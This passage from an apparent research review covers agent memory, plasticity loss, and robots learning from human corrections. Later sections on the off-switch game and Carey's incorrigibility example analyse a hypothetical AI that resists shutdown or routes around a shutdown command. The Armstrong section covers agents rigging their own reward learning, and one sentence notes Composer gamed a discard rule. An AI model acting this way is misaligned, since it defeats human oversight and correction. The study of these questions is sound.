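A third approach is to test a lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, have the agent write each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what to do differently and what should happen as a result. The agent then tests the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to reveal whether it is too broad, and 16 that the agent could already solve. The system stores the lesson only if it brings a clear gain and does almost no damage. If the lesson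 fails only in certain situations, the agent may narrow it once and try again.

In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed. Another 101 improved performance on the tasks they were meant for but did not pass, and they failed on 22.8% of the tasks designed to expose them. A system that tested only for improvement would have stored those 101 too. When Tang and colleagues left out the tasks designed to expose bad lessons, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

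This testing requires a lot of computation. Comparing results with and without a lesson on 40 tasks takes up to 80 runs, and the agent can propose three lessons after each real task. Sixteen tasks is also a small sample, since a lesson that passes all of them could still fail in about one in six similar cases. A larger limitation is that the method works only when a program can check the outcome. A program can check whether an order went through, but not whether a memo has the right tone for its readers. To test lessons about what a user wants, an assistant would usually have to ask the user.

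Even where a program can check the outcome, one round of testing can mislead. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, studied systems that revise the prompts, settings or code of their own memory and keep a revision if it raises their score on a set of questions. At least half of the improvements these systems accepted were no larger than the difference between two tests of an unchanged system. When the researchers reran one system without changing it, it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had failed. Revisions also caused failures on questions they weren't meant to affect, because all questions shared the revised parts. The researchers made the system they had rerun test each revision more than once and accept it only if lasting repairs outnumbered new failures. With this and other changes, its accuracy on unseen questions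 rose by about 3 to 5 points.

Asking a language model to judge lessons takes less effort than testing them, but the results conflict. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen each new lesson in a shopping test. The screening raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that stored only lessons. But adding the approved lessons to the design with temporary advice lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Evidently, a lesson that looks sound can help an agent that has little else to go on and still hurt one that has the records.

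### Records that grow without limit

The argument against keeping every record is that an agent in constant use never stops producing them. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an unmanaged memory grows in proportion to use and becomes slower to search. They also warn that repeated summarising distorts facts, so they want some consolidation, with checks before anything enters the long-term store. Zhang and colleagues also accept the point about growth. They think raw episodes cannot be a long-term solution because an agent can't easily combine pieces of them to deal with a new situation.

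The agent's context is more limited than its storage, since text takes up little disk space. More examples also don't always help. Qwen did better on household chores with five retrieved attempts (96.0%) than with one (86.0%) or ten (91.3%). As the store grows, performance depends heavily on retrieving the right attempts.

An agent can also limit memory growth by deleting episodes instead of turning them into lessons. Xiong and colleagues cut the patient-records agent's memory from 1,012 records to 248, and its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%. The deletion required a reliable check on which records were useful, and the agent faced thousands of similar questions. An assistant that helps one person with many different things may need a record only once a year, and a rule that deletes rarely used records would remove it.

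Some abstraction therefore seems necessary, but an agent doesn't have to revise its lessons after every task or delete the episodes behind them. If it keeps the episodes, it can go back to them to rewrite a lesson that turns out to be wrong. Revising lessons less often also helps. When GPT-5.4 consolidated 32 puzzles at a time instead of one, it scored 59.0% after 400 puzzles instead of 43.2%, though this was still well short of the 76.6% it scored with the solutions themselves.

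## Neural networks that learn less from later data

An agent that keeps its lessons as text can delete a bad one, even if it later comes back. Errors in a network's weights are harder to remove because training spreads the effect of each experience over millions or billions of weights, and no single weight holds a rule such as "look in the cabinets first". Developers can go back to an older copy of the network, retrain from scratch, or keep training and hope that the new data outweighs the old.

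Further training is usually the cheapest option, but it works only if the network can still learn. By 2024, experiments with simulated robots and image classifiers had shown that networks can lose much of this ability. More recently, researchers have studied whether large language models lose it too.

### A robot that stopped learning

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent was trained to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent stored a record of every step in a *replay buffer* and trained on random samples from it. Normally it updated its weights once per step, but in this experiment it made 100,000 updates on the records of its first 100 steps before continuing as normal. It never recovered, even after collecting and training on almost a million new records.

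*Primacy bias* is a tendency to overfit first experiences, fitting their accidental details so closely that later learning suffers. Ordinary training favours early records because they have been in the buffer longest. If an agent draws one record at random per step, by step T it has drawn the record from step t about ln(T/t) times on average. After a million steps, that is about 7 times for the record from step 1,000 and 0.7 times for the one from step 500,000. Real agents draw many records at once, which raises both figures by the same factor.

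A robot that runs badly also collects poor data, so the agent might have failed because its data was bad or because it couldn't learn from good data. A second experiment separates these explanations. The agent trained without an artificial start, and nine updates per step were enough to make it perform poorly. The researchers then gave the data in its buffer to an identical agent with new random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance.

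This applies the fresh-start test to a network's weights. A new network could learn from the data the failed agent had already collected, so the failure came from what training had done to the agent's weights. But the new agent also collected more data as it improved, so the old buffer alone may not have been enough for it to reach its final performance.

### Wiping the network and keeping the records

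Nikishin and colleagues addressed this by replacing some or all of the weights with random ones at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. On the robot tasks, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps, which raised the average score, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, from 501 to 656. For an agent playing Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers, and the score rose from 0.380 to 0.478.

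Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, because the agent could relearn from the buffer. Emptying the buffer as well did serious harm. Resets brought no major benefit on a task the agent already handled well.

Resets are less attractive for an assistant that people are using. *AltNet* (2025) points out that a network can act in its environment just after a reset, while it is still untrained. Poor performance for a few thousand steps matters little in a simulator, but an assistant's users would notice it. Resetting also requires the developer to keep the original records, which may be a problem if they are private conversations.

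### Are the early data to blame?

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment on a simpler task and explained the result differently. The agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. During the heavy early training, these estimates became enormous, even for situations in the buffer. If overfitting were the cause, the estimates for those situations should have been accurate, because the network had been fitted to them.

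The likely cause is that the agent trains its estimates partly on its other estimates. If it overrates an action it has never tried, it can use the inflated figure as a target and raise further estimates to match. The training algorithm's momentum, which carries each change over into later updates, then speeds up the growth. Many of the agents recovered, but slowly. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the network's internal signals to a fixed size, a one-line code change, the estimates stayed reasonable and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed. They also found that estimates could explode at any point in training, which makes "primacy" a doubtful name for this part of the problem.

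Both explanations seem to be partly right. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three robot tasks with noise in the sensors or motors. Results on the two harder tasks improved with methods meant to preserve the ability to learn. Across the tasks, the advantage of resets grew with sensor noise. The loss of learning ability was greatest early in training, as the primacy account would suggest, but exploding estimates did more damage in the hardest settings.

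Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word, which doesn't involve estimating future reward, so any loss of learning ability during this training must have another cause.

### Losing the ability to learn

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested image classifiers on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of image, such as cats and houses, using a new pair from the roughly half a million possible with 1,000 kinds of image. The networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can learn only very simple distinctions.

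*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn from new data. Loss of plasticity differs from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data makes a network worse at things it learned before. Forgetting can't explain the falling scores, because each test covered only the two kinds of image the network had just trained on. If an assistant learned through its weights, forgetting would make it lose a user's old corrections, and loss of plasticity would make it learn more slowly from new ones. In the recursion from the first section, loss of plasticity lowers *k*, the share of an error that feedback removes, even for errors the assistant hasn't made yet.

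In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 5 kinds of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. They kept training it on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the results. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same kinds. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it reduced accuracy, and by the end the older network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

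They also trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse with each change. Even on an unchanging floor, the ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

Many of the units in these networks had become almost inactive, and the weights had grown. The proposed remedy, *continual backpropagation*, gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. It kept the image classifiers learning, and it kept the ant learning when combined with a small penalty on large weights. The penalty alone also helped in many cases.

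### Do language models lose it too?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline was small but began earlier in smaller models. It followed roughly

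T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights, not counting the vocabulary table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion, so if the formula holds at that size, the model had passed the point before its release. But the largest model in the experiment had only 314 million weights. Changing languages abruptly may also speed up the decline, since a small model that saw all eight languages mixed together took longer to fall below its starting level.

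Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in a model with 1 billion weights, reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. After the same instruction training, the version first trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version first trained on 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. Both results fit the formula, but Springer and colleagues explain them differently. They found that long training makes a network more fragile, so a change of the same size destroys more of its existing knowledge, which is closer to forgetting than to an inability to learn.

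In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the nearest equivalent to the overtrained robot. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to imitate worked maths solutions, using either 2 or 32 passes through the set, and then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The 2-pass version gained 7.9 points and reached an average of 17.0 on eight benchmarks, while the 32-pass version gained 4.9 and reached 14.9. The 32-pass version put so much probability on a single next word at each step that it rarely produced alternatives for the reinforcement learning to reward.

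Averaging the overtrained weights with the original model's and fully resetting a few neurons to their original state raised the final score to 17.5. The paper reports a gain of 12.1 points from this partial reset, but the reset had first cut the score from 10.0 to 5.4, so 4.6 of those points only made up for that drop. The test was also deliberately extreme, with 32 passes through the data.

Forgetting may be the more immediate problem for language models that keep learning. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small models twenty invented facts one after another, including one about a metal that melts when cooled. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, a model could afterwards answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%. In a separate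 test, how well a model remembered an earlier fact depended on how they taught the later ones, and how they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference.

Most of the invented facts contradicted what the models had already learned, so they were a little like corrections. The loss was also only partial, because even when a model failed every question about a fact, it typically still gave the original statement a higher probability than it did before being trained on that fact.

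### Assistants that keep training after release

Most assistants' weights stay fixed between releases. One reason, according to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), is that benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights and go out of date when the weights change.

The coding tool Cursor is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turned users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards and released a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Cursor's code-suggestion model learned from which suggestions people accepted, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

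Both systems pool everyone's interactions to train a shared model. Each Composer update uses billions of tokens because the signal from users is noisy. One person's interactions are therefore unlikely to change the weights much, whether they would lock in a misunderstanding or correct one.

Adapting a model's weights to a single user still seems to be a research topic. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights while it is in use and trains repeatedly on stored experiences. In their test, the agent forgot less than one that kept its experiences in its context. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) addresses how widely each piece of feedback should apply. For example, a user who asks for a shorter answer about train times may still want a long one about her contract.

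### How much does the path of training matter?

AI alignment researchers are interested in path dependence more broadly, because they want to know whether early training decides what kind of system a model becomes. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. This definition covers chance differences between runs as well as the effects of order.

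If path dependence is strong, developers could check a model's goals halfway through training, while it is still simple enough to examine, and expect the result to hold at the end. Small early interventions could also have large effects. But two companies using nearly the same method might end up with very different models. If path dependence is weak, their models should be similar, but a late reorganisation of the network could change the goals that an early check had found.

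Once a network has solved part of a task, training puts little pressure on it to find another solution, so the first one may stay. It is also plausible that a more efficient mechanism develops later and replaces it. Hebbar and Hubinger took no firm position between the two.

In the comments on the post, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, offered some evidence against strong path dependence. Language models of many sizes develop *induction heads*, components that help them continue repeated patterns, at about the same point in training. Another commenter described a small network trained with a weight penalty for 100 steps and then without one. For at least 5,000 steps, its solution stayed different from that of a network that had never had the penalty. Someone objected that this shouldn't count as path dependence, since ordinary training wouldn't take that route. Robert Kirk argued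 that path dependence varies from one training process to another. Hubinger agreed, and suggested treating it as something developers could influence.

Later experiments show that the history of training can matter for safety. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models given safety data early in their initial training generally resisted attacks better after later training on harmless maths. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two copies of a model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of initial training, which were web text for one and safety data for the other. After identical fine-tuning, the copies matched in capability, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests, but they diverged after further identical training because their weights differed in a way the usual tests had not detected. Because the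 copies had seen different data, this result isn't evidence that order alone matters.

Someone replying to Hebbar and Hubinger predicted that the path dependence most relevant to safety would arise when a model's behaviour affects its own training data. This happens in reinforcement learning, but not when a model learns to predict text that people wrote. The four-legged robot affected its own data, but a simulator gave it accurate rewards, so a new network could learn from its records. Composer's behaviour could affect which failures counted, because the company at first discarded examples with invalid commands. The model learned to issue such commands on tasks it would probably fail, and a new network trained on the remaining examples would not have seen those failures either.

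## Robots whose model leaves out what the user wants

A learner with accurate feedback and a healthy network can still go wrong if its designers left what the user wants out of the goals it can learn. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot arm that carries a cup past a user, who pushes it away because she wants it further from her body. The arm measures its distance from the table but not from people, and her push happens to lower it. It therefore learns to stay close to the table, which she never asked for, and learns nothing about keeping its distance from her.

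The robot arm stores a model of its user as a set of numbers for how much she cares about each thing on a list. Her correction was sincere, and the software handled it as designed.

### From a push to a lesson

The arm compares possible paths by their *features*, which are measurable properties such as height above the table or the tilt of the cup. Each feature has a weight, and the cost of a path is the weighted sum:

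cost = θ₁ · height + θ₂ · tilt + …

The arm plans the cheapest path and follows it. When the user pushes, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path she would prefer. It then compares the two paths and changes each weight:

new weight = old weight − α · (feature on the bent path − feature on the old path),

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the push lowers the total height along the path from 30 to 25 and α is 0.02. The weight on height then rises by 0.1. Height has become more expensive, so the arm plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

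This rule follows from an assumption about people, which is that they are *noisily rational*. They tend to choose pushes that lead to a cheap path without much effort, but not always the best one. The probability of a push is proportional to

exp[ −β · (cost of the resulting path + effort of the push) ].

The parameter β measures how closely the person's choices follow the costs. If two pushes differ by 1 in total cost, she is e^β times as likely to choose the lower-cost one. That is about 20 times as likely when β is 3, while at β = 0 she pushes at random.

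Earlier methods fixed β in advance. They allowed for a clumsy user but not for one whose goal was missing from the robot's list, so they treated every push as evidence for one of the listed goals.

### How a learner becomes certain of something false

Giving the robot a full probability distribution over its goals doesn't solve this problem. The ideal Bayesian learner in the first section recovered from odds of a million to one because the right hypothesis was on its list. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the right hypothesis is missing, the learner's probability ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the starting beliefs and the true source of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to much richer models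 and showed that the probability gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts the data on average.

Take a fair coin and a learner that allows only two possibilities, a 0.6 chance of heads or a 0.2 chance. For a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of q, the divergence is

D(q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/q) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/(1 − q)).

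This is about 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.223 for 0.2, so the learner will settle on 0.6. Each head is three times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.2, and each tail is half as probable, so one head and one tail multiply the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5. If the learner starts with even odds and sees 10 heads in 20 tosses, it is 98% sure of 0.6. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are more than 600 million to one. The extra feedback has made the learner more confident, but its forecast is no more accurate because it still expects 60% heads.

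Berk also showed that the learner may never settle on one answer. If the two possibilities are 0.6 and 0.4, both are equally far from the truth, and the odds between them depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. Over a long series of tosses, the learner can become almost certain of 0.6 and later almost certain of 0.4.

Starting again would not help, because a new learner with the same list and the same tosses would reach the same conclusion. Misspecification is therefore not a case of lock-in, and the designer has to change the list. If the list had included 0.5, that hypothesis would have led 0.6 by about 8 to 1 after the same 100 tosses.

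The learner could notice that something is wrong if it compared its hypotheses with the data as well as with each other. A count of 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is more than six standard deviations below the 600 that the favoured hypothesis predicts. But such a check needs a lot of data. After 20 tosses, when the learner is already 98% sure, 10 heads where it expected 12 would not be unusual.

### Learning less from a push that fits nothing

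Bobu and colleagues built a check of this kind into the robot arm. The arm estimates β from each push instead of using a fixed value. The easiest way to lower the cup is to push straight down, so a mostly sideways push would be inefficient and suggests that the user wanted something else.

The software calculates the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the effort she made:

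β = k / [ 2 · (E − E*) ].

Here E is the squared force of her push, E* is the smallest value that would have had the same effect on the features, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push (7 for this arm). Suppose E is 10. If E* is 9, β is 3.5, so the push was an efficient way to change the features. If E* is 2, β is about 0.4, and the known features explain the push poorly.

The arm then turns β into a probability that the push was about something on its list, and multiplies the usual change in the weights by that probability. A push that fits a known goal therefore changes the weights nearly as much as usual, while one that fits none of them changes the weights almost not at all.

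To find out what values of β to expect, the researchers had 12 people push a robot arm that was carrying a cup. Each person tried to change one feature: the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn during this test. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β as if the arm's model had included only some of these features. β was close to zero when the model left out the feature the person was trying to change, and significantly higher when the model included it. Pushes meant to change a missing feature also changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned the wrong things from them.

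In a second experiment, 12 people corrected a robot arm that learned as they pushed. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and its model had a feature for the problem in only half of the tasks. The new rule kept the arm's path significantly closer to the right one than the old rule did when the feature was missing. There was no significant difference when the feature was present, so the new rule's caution did no measurable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule.

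But they didn't report that the arm had done the task better or understood them better. The new rule keeps the arm from learning the false lesson, but the arm still doesn't do what the user wants. Even if she pushed it away on every trip, it would come just as close on the next.

### When a wrong goal fits the correction

The check relies on the user's behaviour looking odd under every goal on the list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested this with whole demonstrations, in which people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. (The paper also reports the two push experiments, but with the same statistics, so it doesn't replicate them.) The arm could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, staying near the table and avoiding a laptop. It kept a probability for every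 combination of 19 sets of weights and 9 values of β.

Twelve people first showed the arm how to avoid the laptop, and in ten cases it identified that goal with high confidence. They then showed it how to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the three concerns. This time the arm spread its probability over all the goals at the lowest values of β. This is the desired result, since no available goal explained what they were doing.

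Then the researchers changed the starting position, so that some of the paths that kept clear of the user's body also kept clear of the laptop. The arm inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the user cared about the laptop. Other people with the same aim took a short path that did not avoid the laptop, and the arm's confidence stayed low. When the arm used all 12 demonstrations together, its confidence was low overall, though the laptop was still the slightly more likely explanation.

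A robot's confidence can also be low when the right goal is on its list. When people tried to show the arm how to stay close to the table, they lowered it gradually, while the mathematically best path drops at once and stays low. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor match for the right goal, and the arm needed all 12 demonstrations to identify it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell whether a goal is missing from the list or the assumption about how people behave is wrong.

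They consider a wrong goal that fits the demonstration well to be the more fundamental problem, and expect it to get worse as robots can represent more goals. If a robot can represent only three concerns, a strange demonstration often fits none of them, but if it can represent thousands, something will nearly always fit, and only a varied set of demonstrations can rule it out. A language model can represent almost any goal a user could put into words, so its misunderstandings should be especially hard to notice from a single message.

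### Should the robot do as it is told?

A user whose pushes have no lasting effect can still give an order. People sometimes give orders that go against their own interests, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should disobey.

Their model belongs to a family that began with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016). In a CIRL game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities and learns from what the human does. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applied the idea to shutdown. If the robot is unsure what the human wants and the human is at least somewhat rational, the robot expects to do better by not disabling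 its off switch, because the human's decision to use the switch is evidence that the robot's plan was bad.

In Milli and colleagues' version, the human orders an action in each round, and the robot either obeys or does what it estimates is best for her. If the robot's model is right and the human sometimes makes mistakes, the best possible robot earns more reward than one that always obeys. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only orders that are best for her.

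The result changes when the robot's list of features is wrong. In simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with the right list, but it still did better than one that followed every order.

Suppose a robot arm can take a low, middle or high path, and height is the only feature in its model. The low path is best if the user prefers low paths, and the high path is best if she prefers high ones, but no preference about height makes the middle path the single best choice. If she orders the middle path because it is furthest from her body, the arm can only treat the order as a mistake, and it will take another path. If the model also included distance from her body, the arm could account for the order. An unnecessary feature, such as distance from a lamp she doesn't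 care about, gives the arm one more possible reason to treat an order as correct. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten rounds in their simulations. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. A robot that picks whichever preferences make the order most probable should nearly always find that it would have obeyed, provided its list of features is complete. If the robot often finds that it would have disobeyed, it stays obedient from then on. This method raised the reward of robots with missing features without lowering the reward of the others.

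Bobu and colleagues' robot arm learns less from a correction when no goal explains it. Milli and colleagues' robot responds to nearly the same signal by obeying more. A robot can do both by following the user's request this time without drawing a general lesson from it, which is probably the best policy for a request it can't explain. The user gets what she wants, though she has to ask again next time.

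### An error where the robot has no doubt

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these arguments for deference assume the robot is uncertain about the right things. Someone has to program the reward function, including how it depends on the human's unknown preferences, and that program may contain a bug.

In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action whose value depends on the human's preference, θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action's true value is 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

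The faulty system is unsure about θ, as the theory recommends, and can learn about it from orders. But it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human does can give it a reason to choose the safe action. If she orders a shutdown after it has started on the risky path, it carries on, because it calculates that stopping is worse whatever θ is. There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and θ = 1, which results in a loss of 50 and so lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders she gives.

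A hard-coded shutdown command solves the problem in the simplest case. The human orders the safe action first and then a shutdown. A system without the fault takes the safe action and scores 1. A faulty one starts on the risky path and then shuts down, scoring 0, so the average score is 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route where the command doesn't work, it will take that route.

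Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes systems that work correctly shut down too, so nobody benefits. The second is to make shutdown worth exactly as much to the system as carrying on. This works if avoiding the command leaves the system slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the system slightly better off, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

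Milli and colleagues' initial period of obedience doesn't catch every such error either. Suppose the system's model treats two actions as one. Whenever the human orders the better action, the order matches what the system expected, so it detects no error. Once the period is over, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the system will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

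The 10% chance of a bug and the loss of 50 are invented, so the example doesn't show how often real systems would behave like this. It does show that a system that is uncertain about a user's wishes may still fail to defer to the user if the error is in a part of its model that it treats as certain. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The system should also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL but doesn't provide one.

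The objection still stands. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues' result and Carey's as limits on deference, alongside Christiano's argument that deference may be stable if training rewards it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has shown that researchers can solve games of this kind in complex settings as well as toy ones, but this requires a model that predicts how a person will respond to the assistant, and that model can also be wrong.

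### Adding the missing goal

Giving a robot a longer list of possible goals makes it more obedient, but also makes a wrong goal more likely to fit the evidence. Recent work therefore tries to add the right goal when the user needs it, and to collect evidence that distinguishes it from the other goals.

In a method from 2021, the user teaches a robot a new feature by moving its arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns the feature from a few such movements. But moving the arm changes many things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, put a harmless cup next to the laptop, and none of their models learned from arm movements that only the laptop mattered. They then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop,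 so nothing else could explain the change, and one of their models learned roughly the right feature. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is not yet clear whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

Words can also clarify which goal a physical correction is meant to serve. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined words with physical corrections for a simulated car and a robot arm. A driver who steers away from traffic cones may also be steering towards a puddle. If she adds "Stay far from the cones!", a language model marks the cones as the relevant feature, and the system mostly changes that feature's weight. This cut the error in the learned weights by over 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone. However, the cones already had to be on the system's list of features.

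*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method that uses a user's correction to change the list of features in the robot's model. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronic devices, and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. In a simple navigation test that needed all three operations, the method scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features.

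The researchers also gave a simulated robot arm five corrections in a row, changing the objects on the table between corrections. The new method learned the user's goal after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features.

Most people would share all the goals in these tests, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from tissues. The paper acknowledges that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, because it relies on the language model's common sense. If a user cares about a wooden bowl because it was her grandmother's, the robot may stop taking the bowl into account. This resembles the complaint that chat assistants treat each user as the average user.

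Other systems keep the set of goals open throughout. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes new goals after each round of conversation, revises old ones and removes those that no longer fit. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds evidence from the user's actions. In cooking tasks with no fixed set of goals, this approach did better than the earlier method and better than using words or actions alone.

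A robot can also ask the user when it is unsure what she wants. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on the observation that people's demonstrations vary little in whatever those people are paying attention to. If the distance from the laptop varies a lot across demonstrations, the user may not care about it, or she may care but have been busy keeping the cup upright. The robot tells her that it is unsure how to handle that distance and asks for new demonstrations.

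In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations after such a request improved the robot's behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its behaviour got worse by 0.018 when it asked for more demonstrations without giving a reason, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned so far. These effects are small, and the researchers made sure the robot always asked about the right feature. The feature also has to be on a list of candidates, which a language model can narrow down to what a typical person would care about. The language model could therefore remove an unusual wish before the robot can ask about it.

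The request also changes how people demonstrate. A user concentrating on the laptop may pay less attention to the angle of the cup, and the robot could infer from this that the angle doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot rely on the new demonstrations mainly for the feature it asked about, and on the old ones for everything else.

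## Systems that influence the feedback meant to correct them

In the last section, the robot misread people's sincere corrections. Correction can also fail when the system understands the feedback perfectly but has helped to produce it, because feedback can correct a system only if it contains information that the system did not put there. If an assistant persuades a user that her memo should be upbeat, her later praise for the upbeat draft is weak evidence that the draft is right.

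### An agent that chooses its teacher

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The goal is a *reward function*, a rule that scores every possible course of events. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child can expect a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor", because becoming a doctor is harder.

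Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and will ask the mother. Now suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her, whatever she answers. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking her is worse by either standard, because a future banker gets 9 points instead of 10 and a future doctor gets 0 instead of 1. The child accepts a sure loss of 1 point to get a goal that is easier to satisfy.

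A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn. It is *unriggable* if

Σ P(h | policy) · E(h) is the same for every policy.

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, a policy is a way of choosing actions, and E(h) is the average of the reward functions that the process might assign after h, weighted by their probabilities. The condition must also hold from any point partway through a history.

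*Uninfluenceable* learning meets a stricter condition. Facts about the world settle which reward function R is right, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | world) · P(world | h), summed over the possible worlds.

The child's learning process can fall into any of these classes, depending on the parents. If they always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact. If each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", regardless of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half either way. But the child can still influence the result, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the two disagree. If the child knows in advance which parent will say "banker" and which will say "doctor", the process is riggable.

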